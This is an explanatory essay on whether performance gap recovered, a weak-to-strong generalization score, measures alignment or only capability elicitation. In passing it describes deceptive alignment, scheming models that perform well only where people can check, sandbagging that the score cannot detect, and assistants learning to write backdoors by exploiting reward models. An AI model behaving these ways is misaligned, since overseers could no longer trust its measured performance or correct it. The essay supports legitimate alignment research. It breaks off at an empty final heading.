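# Does performance gap recovered measure alignment or capability elicitation?

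## What performance gap recovered is and what is in dispute

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for how well a capable language model learns from a less capable one. A small model labels some data, making some mistakes, and a large model then trains on those labels. The score gives the large model's lead over the small one as a fraction of the lead it would have had if it had trained on correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the score in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), and later work has kept their formula. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls PGR a "commonly adopted criterion".

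Burns and colleagues intended performance gap recovered as a tool for alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them want. But the large model may have been able to do the task before it was trained on the small model's labels. If so, a high score might show only that the training got the model to use an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation. People who use the score disagree, often without saying so, about whether it measures alignment or elicitation.

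### Why a small model takes the human's place

Developers steer today's assistants mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. This works when people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues ask what happens when they can't. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

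Nobody can yet run that experiment with a model that surpasses people across the board. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier research either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models weaker than themselves. They proposed an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system. This setup works with any pair of models and any task, and experiments are quick because they need no human participants. Researchers also have the correct answers, which a human overseeing a superhuman system would not, so they can check what the large model learned.

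The OpenAI method reverses distillation, in which engineers train a small model on a large model's outputs to get a cheaper copy of it. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), calls the method "reverse distillation".

### The experiment step by step

Burns and colleagues started with a task, a performance measure, and a dataset with gold labels, which they treated as correct. They converted every language dataset into binary decisions. A multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was right. They included equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that guessing would score 50%.

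1. The researchers split the training data in half. Items that share a question or a premise go into the same half, so that nothing leaks across.
2. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
3. The weak supervisor predicts the answers for the second half. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels. In the language tasks they are probabilities ("80% likely to be correct") and not bare verdicts.
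4. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and it sees no gold labels in training.
5. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. This is the strong ceiling.
6. They score all three models on a separate test set, against gold labels.

OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. All were base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

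The student is trained to match its supervisor's labels, so it is not obvious that it should ever be more accurate than they are. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, it would copy its supervisor. In practice, though, the data are limited and training is short. The LessWrong post compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos who considers only grammatical sentences. That reader can't learn the typos, so they learn something close to the corrected text. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, describes the same thing in terms of probability. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger leaning towards the truth.

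### The formula and its values

The score combines the three test results:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 10 of them, so PGR is 0.5.

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with flawed labels as the same model did with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly always scores 0, but a student can also score 0 without imitating. If the supervisor and the student each get 60 of 100 items right, PGR is 0 whether the student copied the supervisor's 40 mistakes or made 40 others.

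PGR is negative when the student does worse than the supervisor. In the example, a student at 55% has a PGR of −0.25. PGR is above 1 when the student beats the ceiling, so a student at 84% has a PGR of 1.2. This can happen because the ceiling is only another trained model, and its training may not have produced the best performance it is capable of. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical treatment of weak-to-strong learning, states that PGR "usually" lies between 0 and 1.

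PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling 62%, one point of noise in the student's result moves PGR by 0.5. If the supervisor beats the ceiling, the sign flips. For example, with a supervisor at 62%, a ceiling at 60% and a student at 64%, PGR is −1 even though the student scored highest. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the score as invalid in such cases. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its main results because all three of its models were almost perfect on them, which left no gap to recover.

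The formula also works with measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI used one that depends on how well a model ranks correct items above incorrect ones, regardless of the cut-off between them. PGR figures based on different measures are not strictly comparable, even for the same task.

### Ability, intent and alignment

Elicitation means getting a model to do a task using knowledge or skill it already has. In this dispute, alignment means that a model pursues its supervisor's intent, whether or not it is able to carry it out. That intent is what the supervisor wants judged or done, which may differ from the supervisor's labels, since these can contain mistakes.

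Suppose an editor asks a proofreader, who has a better eye than she does, to mark every error in a manuscript. On a sample page, with the editor sitting beside him, he finds them all. Working alone, he marks only the kinds of error he has seen her catch, because those are the ones she will check. The sample page elicited his ability, but it gave the editor no assurance that he would use it on the other three hundred pages.

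A system can also be aligned and still perform badly because it lacks knowledge. In a widely used definition, Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys apples because he mistakenly believes his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned on this definition. More knowledge would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, from an ordinary mistake. For example, a system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

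Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but few people make that their aim in life. Likewise, the strong student is trained to match the weak labels, but it doesn't follow that the trained model is "trying" to match them.

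OpenAI's earlier paper on its code-writing model Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), defined the distinction in terms that researchers can test. A model counts as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than its pretraining used, can draw out a latent ability to do it. It counts as "intent misaligned" if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. The researchers placed three worked examples before each programming problem. The models wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, even when they were instructed to write correct code regardless. The researchers concluded that the models could do better but didn't. They assumed but did not show that the models could recognise such an instruction.

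Neither this test nor PGR fits cleanly under elicitation or alignment. A student that falls short of its ceiling meets the first half of the Codex condition, because the ceiling shows that the same model can do better. Whether it meets the second half depends on whether the student could tell that the researchers wanted the right answer and not a forecast of the supervisor's label. The standard weak-to-strong experiment does not check this. Someone who defines alignment by outputs, as the Codex paper does, will see PGR as more of an alignment measure than someone who defines it by motives, as Christiano does.

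The "supervisor's intent" in these experiments is the researchers' intent, expressed through the gold labels, because the supervisor is a small classifier with no intent of its own. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a critique of the whole concept of alignment, objects that people often reconstruct an intention after seeing a bad outcome, so that almost any harm can count as "unintended". It asks for targets that are fixed beforehand. Gold labels have that advantage, but using them also makes the intent whatever the labels happen to record.

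### Two readings of a high score

On the elicitation reading, a high PGR means that training on weak labels drew out most of the ability the strong model already had. Burns and colleagues write that the supervisor does not need to teach the strong model anything new and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They argue that this may be enough, because developers could use the elicited judgement to help train an aligned system. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* likewise takes a higher PGR to show that training has extracted the model's full potential, and *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* offers a proof that the method can work "by eliciting latent knowledge from pre-trained LLMs". EleutherAI tried several ways to improve the basic procedure, mostly without success, and suggested that the procedure may already elicit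 nearly everything its strong model knew about the tasks. On this reading, a high score shows that training can draw out a skill, but not how the model would use that skill elsewhere.

On the alignment reading, a high PGR means that the student learned what its supervisor intended. A student trained on weak labels can learn to predict the supervisor's label for each item, or to answer the question the supervisor was trying to answer. The training objective rewards the first. A student that learns the second anyway has followed the intent behind flawed instructions, as one would hope an aligned assistant would. Burns and colleagues similarly write that the student should pick up "the intent of the supervisor" without copying the supervisor's errors. The LessWrong post directly addresses whether weak-to-strong generalization is alignment or capabilities. Its author understands why someone would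 see only capabilities in it, but thinks it matters for alignment because nobody can supply a large set of accurate labels for human values.

### What the score depends on

Neither reading can be better than the number it interprets, and six things shape that number.

- The ceiling. Burns and colleagues say that it should correspond, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows", but it comes from one method of training on one set of labels. If the ceiling in the example had reached 75% instead of 80%, the same student would have scored 0.67 instead of 0.5.
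- The zero point. PGR starts counting at the supervisor's score. A strong model that could reach 68% from a prompt alone, with no training on the task, would owe the supervisor two of its ten points of improvement, and the formula would credit all ten. *Discrepancies are Virtue* adds a second measure for a related reason. It compares the student with a strong model trained directly on a limited set of correct labels, since if that model does better there is little point in using a weak supervisor.
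- The tasks. Burns and colleagues report medians over a collection of language datasets, so the headline figure depends on what is in the collection. Many of the tasks resemble material that the models probably met in pretraining.
- The supervisor's errors. Two supervisors with 60% accuracy can make very different mistakes, and a student will find a mistake that follows a simple rule much easier to copy than one that falls at random.
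- The gold labels. A chess puzzle has a best move. In a dataset of moral scenarios the label records somebody's judgement, and in reward modelling it records which response a rater liked better. For work that no human can evaluate there would be no gold labels, so nobody could compute PGR in the situation that the experiments are meant to represent.
- Salience, or how readily a model represents and uses a concept without being taught it. If the correct concept is also the one that comes most easily to the student, the student may arrive at it with very little help from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among their open questions.

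## OpenAI's plan for turning an elicited classifier into an aligned model

Burns and colleagues saw the strong student as a classifier whose judgements developers could use to train or check another model, not as an aligned system itself. Their plan for doing so is the best case for treating PGR as a measure of alignment, because the plan ends with an aligned system and PGR measures its first step, though not the later ones.

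### From weak labels to an aligned researcher

Burns and colleagues start from the claim that if pretraining has taught a model to write complicated code, the model should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels would then only need to make clear which question the large model should answer.

In an appendix, OpenAI names four judgements worth eliciting this way: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a response faithfully follows an instruction, and whether code has security holes or backdoors. Ideally, developers would elicit several related judgements and check that the answers agree.

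If the resulting classifier is robust enough, it becomes the reward model for training an assistant. If it is too fragile, people can still query it by hand as an "oracle". A programmer might ask it whether a file contains a backdoor, and researchers could rely on such answers while they develop a more robust method.

The end product of the plan is an AI system that does alignment research, an idea from an earlier proposal by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who both co-authored the OpenAI paper. Developers would align the first model able to automate machine learning research. They would test it with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and tools for inspecting its internal workings, then run it at scale to work out how to align much smarter systems. Weak-to-strong training is one of several techniques they could use to align that first model.

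Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) roughly estimates how much weak-to-strong training would contribute to the plan. The plan targets models with up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model, a figure Leike calls an educated guess with sizeable error bars. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover only one of the four orders of magnitude. Another one or two should be covered because judging work is easier than doing it. The rest would have to come from other techniques, such as scalable oversight, which strengthens the human supervisor, for example by having an AI assistant point out flaws in a response.

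For example, a small model might label thousands of code samples as safe or unsafe and get 70% of a test set right. A large model trained on those labels gets 85%, and it would get 90% if trained on correct labels, so PGR is 0.75. The developers then train a coding assistant using the large model's judgments as its reward. They want the assistant to write secure code for people who can't check it, but they measured PGR on the large model, before the assistant existed.

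### The assumptions behind the plan

Burns and colleagues list six assumptions and say that they do not think these necessarily hold by default.

PGR bears most directly on the assumption that the concepts people care about are natural to the model. A superhuman base model would need a concept, such as honesty, that training can feasibly elicit and that extends to unfamiliar cases in a way people would endorse if they understood as much as the model. A high PGR on a truthfulness task is evidence that training can elicit the concept where people already know the answers, but it is much weaker evidence about questions that nobody can answer. The LessWrong post argues that the usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization gives little reason for confidence on such questions. If the student does well because its pretraining data showed people doing the task well, its performance should be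 limited to roughly the best human performance in that data.

Later work has often started from this assumption. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) says that research in the area typically assumes strong models already represent alignment-relevant tasks well. It argues that improving weak supervision requires finding out whether the strong model knows the correct answer.

The plan also assumes that base models have no long-term goals and so are not deceptively aligned, which would mean behaving well in training only to protect their own goals. Burns and colleagues would still fine-tune the large model rather than just ask it for answers it already knows. They argue that a prompt encourages a base model to predict some useful kind of human text, whereas fine-tuning pushes it to output what it knows, however it learned it.

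The plan also assumes either that alignment takes only a small amount of optimisation against the elicited concepts or that developers can make those concepts robust enough to withstand more.

The other three assumptions are about pace and difficulty. Somewhat superhuman models have to arrive long enough before superintelligence for people to use them to finish solving alignment. Moderately superhuman models have to be good enough at alignment research, which might mean a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in compute between supervisor and student. And developers have to be able to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. Measuring PGR across a compute gap of that size can give researchers some evidence about whether the method would work there, but not about whether the gap will be that size or how much time they will have.

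### What PGR leaves out

A model that recognises insecure code will not necessarily write secure code. The knowledge that lets it find a backdoor would also help it hide one, and what it does with that knowledge depends on how developers train it afterwards. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, who now works at Anthropic, says he thinks it would be "pretty easy" to make a malicious version of the company's model Claude that is just as smart and just as able to act on its own. If he is right, a test of what a model knows could give the same result for the malicious version as for the original.

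The formula also leaves out anything the supervisor wanted that the gold labels don't record. Suppose the developers want code that is secure and keeps users' data private, but the labels record only whether a known vulnerability is present. A student that doesn't check for privacy can still reach a PGR of 1. So can a student that relies on a shortcut, such as marking any code that uses a well-known library as secure, if the shortcut fits the test set.

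When OpenAI announced the paper, Burns and colleagues wrote that the critical question was whether the strong model would generalise according to the supervisor's "underlying intent". They reported "close to GPT-3.5-level performance", which is a level of capability and doesn't show that the model has adopted that intent.

The paper also leaves out the reinforcement learning step. In the experiment closest to the plan, which used data for training ChatGPT's reward models, Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning and took reward-model accuracy as the goal. The results were poor even on that measure, and the LessWrong post notes that this limits the method's use in any plan that relies on reward models. Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether developers could optimise against a weakly supervised reward model even if its PGR were high.

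*AI alignment as a translation problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more radical objection. It describes alignment as a recurring process in which two agents check whether they can find plans that both estimate to be net positive. It calls scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization "largely misconceptions" of the problem. PGR does presuppose that a correct answer exists before training starts and that one side has it. The objection is stronger for contested choices than for security holes, which exist whether or not the parties agree about them.

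### When judging is the whole job

The best reply to the charge starts with models that only judge or report. For these models, answering the intended question truthfully is the aligned behaviour, and there is no other behaviour for the test to miss. For example, a code scanner that reports every backdoor it can recognise is doing what its users want.

A definition that Leike published before the OpenAI paper supports this reply. In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), he calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. He adds that the two are hard to distinguish in practice, because it is hard to prove that a system could do something it doesn't do. When a customer service representative fails to answer a question, the caller can't tell whether the representative doesn't know the answer or has been told not to give it.

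The strong ceiling helps with this difficulty because it estimates what the model could do, while the student's score shows what it does do. On Leike's definition, a student that matches a well-trained ceiling is aligned for that task, and one that falls short is to some degree misaligned. It doesn't matter that the ability was there before training, because the definition depends only on whether the model uses it. Burns and colleagues similarly describe today's alignment work as steering "already-capable models". The base version of GPT-4 could produce good text but did not readily follow instructions until it was fine-tuned. Someone who dismisses PGR as mere elicitation would have to say the same of much of the training that turns base models into assistants.

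PGR doesn't quite measure alignment as Leike defines it, because it also depends on the supervisor. Suppose a student scores 70% and its ceiling is 80%. With a supervisor at 60%, PGR is 0.5. If a supervisor at 50% had produced an identical student, PGR would be 0.67, although the student would be doing the task no better relative to what it could do. But a PGR of 1 means the student has reached its ceiling, whichever supervisor was used, and for a pure judging task we can reasonably read that as success at alignment in Leike's sense.

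This argument works well for the oracle. A person reads the classifier's verdict, decides what to do, and can check some verdicts against the truth. The argument depends on gold labels that capture the question people care about and test items that resemble those the model will be used on.

The argument weakens when nobody can check the answers. In his 2023 post, Leike writes that applying weak-to-strong training to tasks without known answers is partly a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he is not a fan of taking it. He adds that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking the leap, which makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". A model's accuracy on questions that people can check is evidence about its other answers only if it treats both kinds of question alike.

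Leike proposes using weak-to-strong training as one check among several. Developers could train their best model with scalable oversight and then have a weakly supervised reward model evaluate it. They could also compare the model's claims with those of copies trained on human labels, with its own answers when the question is rephrased, and with what they know of its inner workings. A model that passed every check would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each added check raises the capability a liar would need. In this role the weakly supervised model only has to report its evaluation, so a high PGR is relevant evidence. But that evidence would be about the checking model, and developers would still have to infer the other model's alignment from the results of the checks.

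### Training an agent on the classifier's scores

The reply doesn't cover the plan's preferred use of the classifier, which is to serve as a reward model for an assistant that acts. That assistant is a second model with its own training.

That changes how much each of the classifier's mistakes matters. PGR counts every mistake equally, so a classifier that is right on 95% of a fixed test set looks excellent. But reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, and some of those score highly because the classifier is wrong about them. If the code scanner in the example wrongly passes a rare kind of backdoor, that error might lower its test score by only a tenth of a point. But an assistant that happens to write such a backdoor during training gets rewarded every time, and may come to write them often.

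Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, concludes that optimising too much against a learned reward model will eventually harm the true objective. Researchers can track the damage with a reference reward model that is not used in training. A growing gap between the two models' scores during training indicates that the assistant is exploiting quirks of the reward model it is trained on. One remedy is to combine several reward models and account for their uncertainty. The same comparison of scores would suit a weakly supervised reward model, with a reward model trained on gold labels as the reference.

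There is little evidence about weakly supervised reward models under this kind of pressure, and most of it is indirect. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a milder stress, a change of dataset. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from much smaller models, using one dataset of human preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness, and then tested them on other datasets about the same quality. One student, trained with the confidence loss, which rewards a model for holding to its own confident predictions, had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its original dataset. For the PGR to be that high, the supervisor and the ceiling must have been almost equally accurate there. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student had a net transfer score of −0.39. This score is the student's lead over its supervisor on the new dataset, in points of accuracy,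 minus any lead the supervisor had on the original one.

Reinforcement learning also changes the data, because the assistant's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. A reward model that loses its advantage on a different set of human preferences is therefore a poor target for optimisation, even if its PGR is high on the original dataset.

Le and colleagues partly fixed the problem by penalising the student for moving its internal representations away from the pretrained model's. When students were trained on one helpfulness dataset and tested on another, this raised their lead over the supervisor from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one student was still 2.61 points behind its supervisor on new data. The improvement fits the elicitation reading, because training on weak labels worked better when it preserved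 more of what the pretrained model already had.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer to the missing step because its experiments use reinforcement learning. The models were trained on reasoning problems, with rewards from scarce data, noisy signals or proxies that needed no human labels. Whether the training generalised depended largely on the models' prior properties, particularly their pretraining and whether their written reasoning supported their answers. Models whose reward levelled off quickly gave correct answers with reasoning that did not support them. PGR would have missed this because it is based only on final answers. Restoring generalisation required training on worked-out reasoning before the reinforcement learning.

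### Is it an alignment technique?

Part of the disagreement comes from the name. Weak-to-strong generalization is a phenomenon, in which a student does better than the labels it learned from, whereas a technique would have to specify who supplies the labels and how the student uses them. PGR can rank such techniques, for instance by showing that the confidence loss beats plain fine-tuning on a given task, but it ranks them only by performance on that task.

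In the LessWrong post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* (2023), Ansh treats the two approaches as ways to train models on work that people have trouble evaluating. Scalable oversight improves the supervision, and weak-to-strong methods improve how the model generalizes from it. Ansh thinks researchers should combine the two freely and compare them in the same experiments. For models that are not scheming (secretly working against their overseers), Ansh suggests hiding the correct answers in some field, letting researchers try any method, and measuring the resulting performance. A performance gap recovered (PGR) experiment fits that description. For scheming models, Ansh finds it unclear how anyone could become confident in weak-to-strong techniques. On this account, PGR is a fair test of a supervision method as long as the model isn't scheming, but it can't establish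 that the model isn't scheming.

Ansh also questions whether weak labels are the right starting point. Some fields, such as secure cryptography, may be as hard as alignment research but much easier to check. Developers could train a model on strong labels in those fields and hope that its good performance generalizes to alignment research. They could also run their tests there, on the same models they plan to deploy. A scheming model could defeat this too, by performing well in the fields people can check and badly in alignment research.

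Other writers place the work within alignment but claim less for it than the plan does. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists weak-to-strong generalization as an alignment agenda aimed at the average case. The review's rationale for the agenda is that researchers should find methods that beat human feedback at supervising stronger models, then track whether those methods fail as capabilities grow. The LessWrong post says solving weak-to-strong generalization would solve alignment only if "solving" meant producing strong generalisations that are always correct in practice.

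In his 2026 post, Leike writes that PGR can measure progress on weak-to-strong generalization, and that automated auditing can measure the alignment of models in actual use. In an audit, an AI agent tries to get the model to misbehave by putting it in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. A second AI model then judges the transcript. Leike considers auditing very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. It also depends on people being able to read and understand what the model did. He regards the problem as unsolved for models whose actions people can't follow, which are the models the plan was meant for.

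## Image classifiers supervised by AlexNet: how the ceiling model sets the score

On a task that consists only of judging, a student that reaches its ceiling can count as aligned in Leike's sense only if the ceiling is a fair estimate of what the model can do. A small image experiment in an appendix by Burns and colleagues is useful for examining that condition, because its two students share one supervisor but have very different ceilings.

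### Two students with the same supervisor

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment to address an objection to their language results. Their large language models had probably seen people doing similar tasks in the pretraining text, which might make the ability unusually easy to elicit. So for the strong models they used two image networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. One is a ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, and the other is a ViT-B/8, a vision transformer.

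The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers froze the DINO networks and trained a linear probe on each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that picks a category from the network's internal features. They used 40,000 images for training and another 10,000 for testing. The ceilings came from probes trained on ImageNet's own labels.

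| DINO network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | Gain over AlexNet | Shortfall from ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 3.0 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 10.7 points | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained almost twice as much accuracy as the ResNet-50 student and ended up more accurate, yet its PGR is 16 points lower. With the ResNet-50's ceiling of 63.7%, the ViT-B/8 student's PGR would be 107%. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference in PGR, since the standard error of each student's accuracy on 10,000 images is about half a point, or 7 points of PGR for the ResNet-50 student and under 3 for the ViT-B/8 student.

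The ViT-B/8 student is the better classifier to use because it is right more often. But its PGR is lower than the other student's, because AlexNet's labels brought out a smaller share of what its features could support. It is also less aligned by Leike's definition, since it falls further short of what it could do.

The experiment is close to pure elicitation. Training the probe did not change the DINO networks, so the information it uses to tell kinds of bird apart must already have been in their features. The probe used AlexNet's labels only to learn which features go with which category.

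The same thing happens with language models. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Llama 2 7B, which scored 40.4% on the multiple-choice exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, supervised the larger Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B. The students scored 44.4% and 44.8%, but their PGRs were 0.39 and 0.22 because their ceilings were 50.9% and 60.9%.

### How the score moves with the ceiling

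In the earlier example, with the supervisor at 60% and the student at 70%, PGR falls from 0.67 to 0.50 as the ceiling rises from 75% to 80%, and it would fall to 0.33 with a ceiling of 90%. PGR falls because the student's 10-point gain is divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which grows from 15 points to 30.

Raising the ceiling by one point multiplies a positive PGR by gap ÷ (gap + 1). That would lower PGR from 58% to 51% for the ResNet-50 student, whose gap is 7.1 points, but only from 41.5% to 39% for the ViT-B/8 student, whose gap is 18.3 points. A poorly trained ceiling therefore inflates PGR, and does so most when the gap is small.

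A small gap between supervisor and ceiling also magnifies noise in PGR. Suppose the supervisor scores 80%, the student 82% and the ceiling 85%, so that PGR is 0.40. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of the student's score is √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.2 points. If the student scored one standard error lower, PGR would be 0.16, and if it scored one standard error higher, PGR would be 0.64. Reducing this error to 0.05 in PGR would take nearly 24,000 test items.

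Testing all three models on the same items reduces the standard error only slightly. If the student and the supervisor disagree on 100 of the 1,000 items, and the student is right on 60 of those and the supervisor on the other 40, the student leads by 2 points, with a standard error of still about 1 point.

Noise in the student's accuracy can make PGR imprecise even when the gap is wide. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), Pythia-1.4B supervised Qwen-7B across a gap of 21 points. The student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042, so the uncertainty was about 1% of the accuracy but 10% of the PGR.

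*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* reports a more extreme case. On grade-school mathematics problems, a Mistral 7B supervisor solved 11.6%, the Llama 3 8B student 9.2% and the ceiling model 12.6%. The student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor, and its PGR was −2.43.

With the same two models, the supervisor beat the ceiling on two other datasets, and the researchers left the PGR column blank for both. PGR divides by the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's, which is negative here, so a student would score higher the further it fell below its supervisor. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%. An ordinary student at 86.6% would get a PGR of about 9. A better student at 90.0%, which the researchers trained only on the labels its supervisor was most confident in, would get −2. On a dataset of moral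 judgements, a student 22 points worse than its supervisor would get nearly 8.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by reporting the three accuracies next to the ratio, or by leaving the ratio out. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) includes the formula for PGR but reports test accuracy instead, on the ground that it gives a more detailed picture.

### Does the ceiling show everything the strong model knows?

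The ceiling set by a gold-trained model can underestimate or overestimate what the strong model could already do. It is too low if training fails to bring out some of that ability, and too high if the model learns something new from the gold labels.

PGR depends partly on how many gold labels the ceiling model is trained on. The ImageNet ceilings were trained on 40,000 images, or about 40 per category, while ImageNet's main training set has well over a million. A probe trained on the full set would very likely do better, and both PGRs would drop if the students' performance stayed the same.

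*Discrepancies are Virtue* tested the ceiling's influence on PGR on a task of estimating people's ages from photographs. The gold labels train the supervisor and are also part of the ceiling's training data. Adding gold labels lowered the student's error, but it also lowered the student's PGR, because the ceiling's error fell faster.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. On a subset of the language tasks in Burns and colleagues' study, linear probes trained on gold labels averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels averaged 82%. In their reward-modelling experiments, they first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This helped the student, but it also helped models trained on gold labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same extra step. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage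 points.

Without that adjustment, the comparison would have been unfair. Suppose an extra training step raises a student's accuracy from 70% to 73%, with the supervisor at 60%. Against the old ceiling of 80%, PGR rises from 0.50 to 0.65. But if the same step would also raise the ceiling to 84%, the correct PGR is 0.54, a much smaller gain.

When reward models are moved to a new dataset, researchers can set the ceiling with a strong model trained on gold labels from either the new dataset or the original one. When Le and colleagues moved their reward models to new preference data, the best students were on average 5.45 points behind the strong model trained on the new dataset, but the strong model trained on the original dataset was also 5.22 points behind it. Weak supervision therefore accounted for only about 0.2 points of the students' shortfall, and the rest came from moving between datasets.

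### Tests in which researchers know the true ceiling

Researchers usually can't check a ceiling because they have no independent record of what a model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and compared the result with the locked model's performance when given the password.

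They tested four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering MMLU questions, and explaining what is wrong with code. Fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations brought the locked models close to their true ceiling on every task except the last. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. These results support the usual practice of treating a gold-trained model as the ceiling.

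The exception was code critiques, where a large gap remained no matter how many demonstrations the model was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because they had built the hidden skill with reinforcement learning, which worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the reference critiques. When they instead fine-tuned the locked model on answers from the strong model whose behaviour the password unlocks, the locked model came very close to the ceiling on every task. So correct labels are not always enough to reveal a model's full ability, because the model must also be able to imitate them well.

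The researchers also tried demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below their true ceiling. The researchers think weak-to-strong generalization probably explains the improvement. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations, which is the situation weak-to-strong experiments are supposed to represent.

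Password locks are artificial, and an ability that fine-tuning recently hid may be easier to recover than one the model never showed. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested models trained with the lock from the start on a toy task, and got broadly similar results. But they note that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, because there may always be a prompt nobody has tried. It is therefore safer to read a measured ceiling as a lower bound on what the model can do.

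This matters for alignment because of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Suppose a model could reach 95% but holds itself at 80%, whether it trains on weak labels or on gold ones. With a supervisor at 60%, the student and the ceiling both score 80%, so PGR is 1. No evidence suggests that this happened in the experiments described here, but PGR could not detect such consistent sandbagging.

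### Students that beat the ceiling

Students can also score above the ceiling. When Le and colleagues tested their best students on the dataset they were trained on, the students scored on average 0.11 points higher than the model trained on gold labels.

Such a result may occur because the supervisor has knowledge the strong model lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested for this by sorting the test questions into four groups, by whether the weak supervisor and a gold-trained copy of the strong model each got them right. When the student was right and the supervisor was wrong, the supervisor's label can't have supplied the answer, so the researchers credit elicitation. On questions that the gold-trained model got right and the supervisor got wrong, students were right 71.9% of the time.

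But the students also benefited from questions that the supervisor could answer and the gold-trained model could not. The researchers conclude that if the student makes full use of both models' knowledge, the real ceiling is significantly higher than the usual one. For example, suppose a gold-trained model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the supervisor gets 60 right, including 8 that the gold-trained model misses. Together they can answer 88. A student that gets 70 right has a PGR of 0.50 against the usual ceiling and 0.36 against the combined one.

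If part of a student's gain came from its supervisor's knowledge, performance gap recovered (PGR) measures some teaching as well as elicitation, and the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model are not enough to separate the two.

### What to do without gold labels

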